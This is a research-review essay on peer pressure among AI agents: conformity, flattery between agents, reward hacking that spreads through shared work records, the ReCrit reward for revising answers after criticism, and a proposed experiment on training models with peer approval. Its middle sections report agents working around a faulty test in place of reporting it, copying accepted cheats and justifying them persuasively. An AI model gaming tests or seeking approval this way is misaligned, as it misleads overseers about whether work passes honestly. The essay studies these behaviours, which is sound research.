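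An agent that gives in to its peers may have been convinced, or it may have changed only its answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of the agent's original premise in the model's internal activity. It reports that agents still represent this premise after giving in, but the evidence varies between models. In Qwen3.5-4B, where 8 percent of agents gave in, the trace was stronger in those agents than in agents whose peers agreed with them. In a Llama model, where 90 percent gave in, it was only 6 percent as strong. Mentioning a rival premise weakened the trace in Llama about as much as giving in did, so a weak trace doesn't prove that the agent was convinced.

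### Flattery between agents

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such agreement makes debates settle too early and leaves them less accurate than a single agent. These findings cover agreement but not flattery.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes this distinction for models that talk to people. Most of the excessive praise it found was for users' work. A benchmark that only records changed answers would miss an agent that keeps its answer but flatters its peers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of praise between agents, though this is the behaviour a rating for engagement would most directly encourage.

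*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* also warns that a sycophantic judge may favour polished or confident answers that contain serious errors. Confidence alone may have less effect than this suggests, since Hussain and Nielbo's models were less likely to follow peers who sounded certain. But those models were choosing their own answers, and a judge that only scores answers may be more easily swayed.

### Cheating that spreads without training

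Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so honest code would always fail it. The rules required agents to report such a problem rather than work around the test. The models' weights stayed fixed.

In the main series of experiments, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

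Approval accounts for part of the copying. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told. But imitation must also play a part, because many agents copied work that the record marked as rejected, which still showed them a method that passed the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

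The effect depended heavily on whether the agent still had the earlier conversation in its context. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The models had not changed, so these results are no evidence of a lasting disposition. Researchers who see agents cheat or conform after peer training should therefore test a copy without that training in the same society before attributing the behavior to the training. Vaid leaves open whether later training a model on the record of accepted cheats would have a lasting effect.

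In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), agents that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning wrote code that other agents used as a reference for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one kind of cheat in 52 to 85 percent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent. On hard tasks, as cheats passed along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the agents justified them more often and more persuasively, although they were not being trained to persuade. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses methods from statistical physics to predict when conformity will turn a whole population of agents towards misaligned behaviour.

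### A reward for changing one's mind correctly

Training could teach models to be more selective about when they give in. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for how its answer changes after criticism. The model answers a science question, receives feedback, and answers again. The feedback may challenge the answer, support it or ask the model to check it, but it doesn't reveal the solution. The tone of the feedback is random, so the model can't learn that criticism always means it was wrong.

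| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let p be the probability that the model's first answer was right. Under ReCrit's reward, keeping that answer earns 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, while switching earns (1 − p) − p, so switching is better only if p is below about 0.41. A reward for the final answer alone would put the threshold at 0.5. ReCrit therefore slightly favors keeping the first answer, and it gives no reward for agreeing with the critic in itself.

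The reward is higher for correcting a mistake than for being right all along, so training could teach a model to give a wrong answer first so that it can correct it. Xu and colleagues apply the training mainly to the second answer, which should limit this.

On tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2 to 51.5 percent for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4 to 55.6 percent for one with 9 billion. Part of the gain came from a separate model that decides the final answer. Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning tended to make models change their answers more often, both for better and for worse, and that rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how models handled criticism.

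ReCrit requires a known right answer, so it can't be applied to questions like whether someone should report a friend who cheats on her taxes. In a simulated society, peers would supply the objections and an outside check would decide the reward. The model could still learn to seek approval, this time from ReCrit's judge.

### A proposed experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model on the approval of simulated peers and then tested whether it conforms, flatters or seeks approval, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a new field. The closest work may be *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025). It places models in a quiz with simulated peers, varies how reliable the peers are and how much reason the model has to trust them, and compares prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to improve the model's performance under peer pressure.

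Such an experiment would need peers with a false belief that the researchers know about. Invented documents could convince the peers that any two remaining options are equally likely, so that they get the Monty Hall problem and hundreds of variants wrong. The model to be trained should answer these correctly before training. Reinforcement learning would then train it on these puzzles and on ordinary questions that the peers judge well, with the peers' average rating as the reward. A second copy would train on correct answers, and a third on randomly shuffled ratings, to show how much further training alone changes a model. El and Zou's experiment lacked this last control.

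Afterwards, each copy would answer new variants in several settings. One setting would mention no peers or ratings. The others would use new peers, built on a different model, with examples of past ratings to show what those peers like. The table gives the answer expected from a model with each disposition.

| What the model has learned | No audience | Peers say "equal" and like agreement | Peers say "equal" and like dissent | Silent peers who like "equal" |
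|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| A false belief | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conformity | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Approval-seeking | Unclear | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

It is hard to predict how an approval-seeking model would answer without an audience, because it may still answer as if it were being judged. A model could also have learned a mixture of conformity, flattery and approval-seeking, so researchers should compare how often each kind of answer appears over many questions and several training runs.

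A model might also learn that whatever most agents believe is true. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an informal post about training on feedback from human communities, raises this worry. Such a model would look like one that conforms in the table. But when asked in private, it should report more confidence in the majority's answer, whereas a model that only goes along with the group would not.

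The examples of past ratings could reveal to the model that it is being tested, so the researchers should repeat the test with beliefs implanted through documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. One copy of the trained model would learn that peers reward "equal" while users want the correct answer, and another would learn the reverse. Because documents that praise a false answer might also persuade the model that it is true, the researchers could add a preference with no right or wrong side, such as whether an answer should begin with its conclusion. They should first try the method on a model deliberately trained to please peers, because otherwise a negative result might only mean that the documents had failed to implant the beliefs.

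The researchers would need to measure flattery separately, for example by comparing how much a model praises peers who rate it with how much it praises peers who don't. They could also run the experiment once with live ratings and once with a finished record from the same peers, to test whether the record protects the model.

*Alignment by Socialization* also proposes an experiment on language models, but its theory addresses a different problem, namely how an agent learns to balance a task against a rule and how long the lesson lasts. In the main case, the rewards reflect human judgments, whereas the peers in the experiment above are deliberately wrong. The theory also applies to bad lessons, since the paper warns that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable conduct as effectively as good conduct.

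The theory predicts that deeper learning takes longer to undo, which suggests a further test. Researchers could train some copies of the model with the misinformed peers for twice as long as others, then switch every copy to well-informed peers and count the ratings needed to restore the right answer. If the model had acquired a false belief or a habit, the copies with more training should take longer to recover. An approval-seeking model might give the right answer as soon as it found out what the new peers liked.
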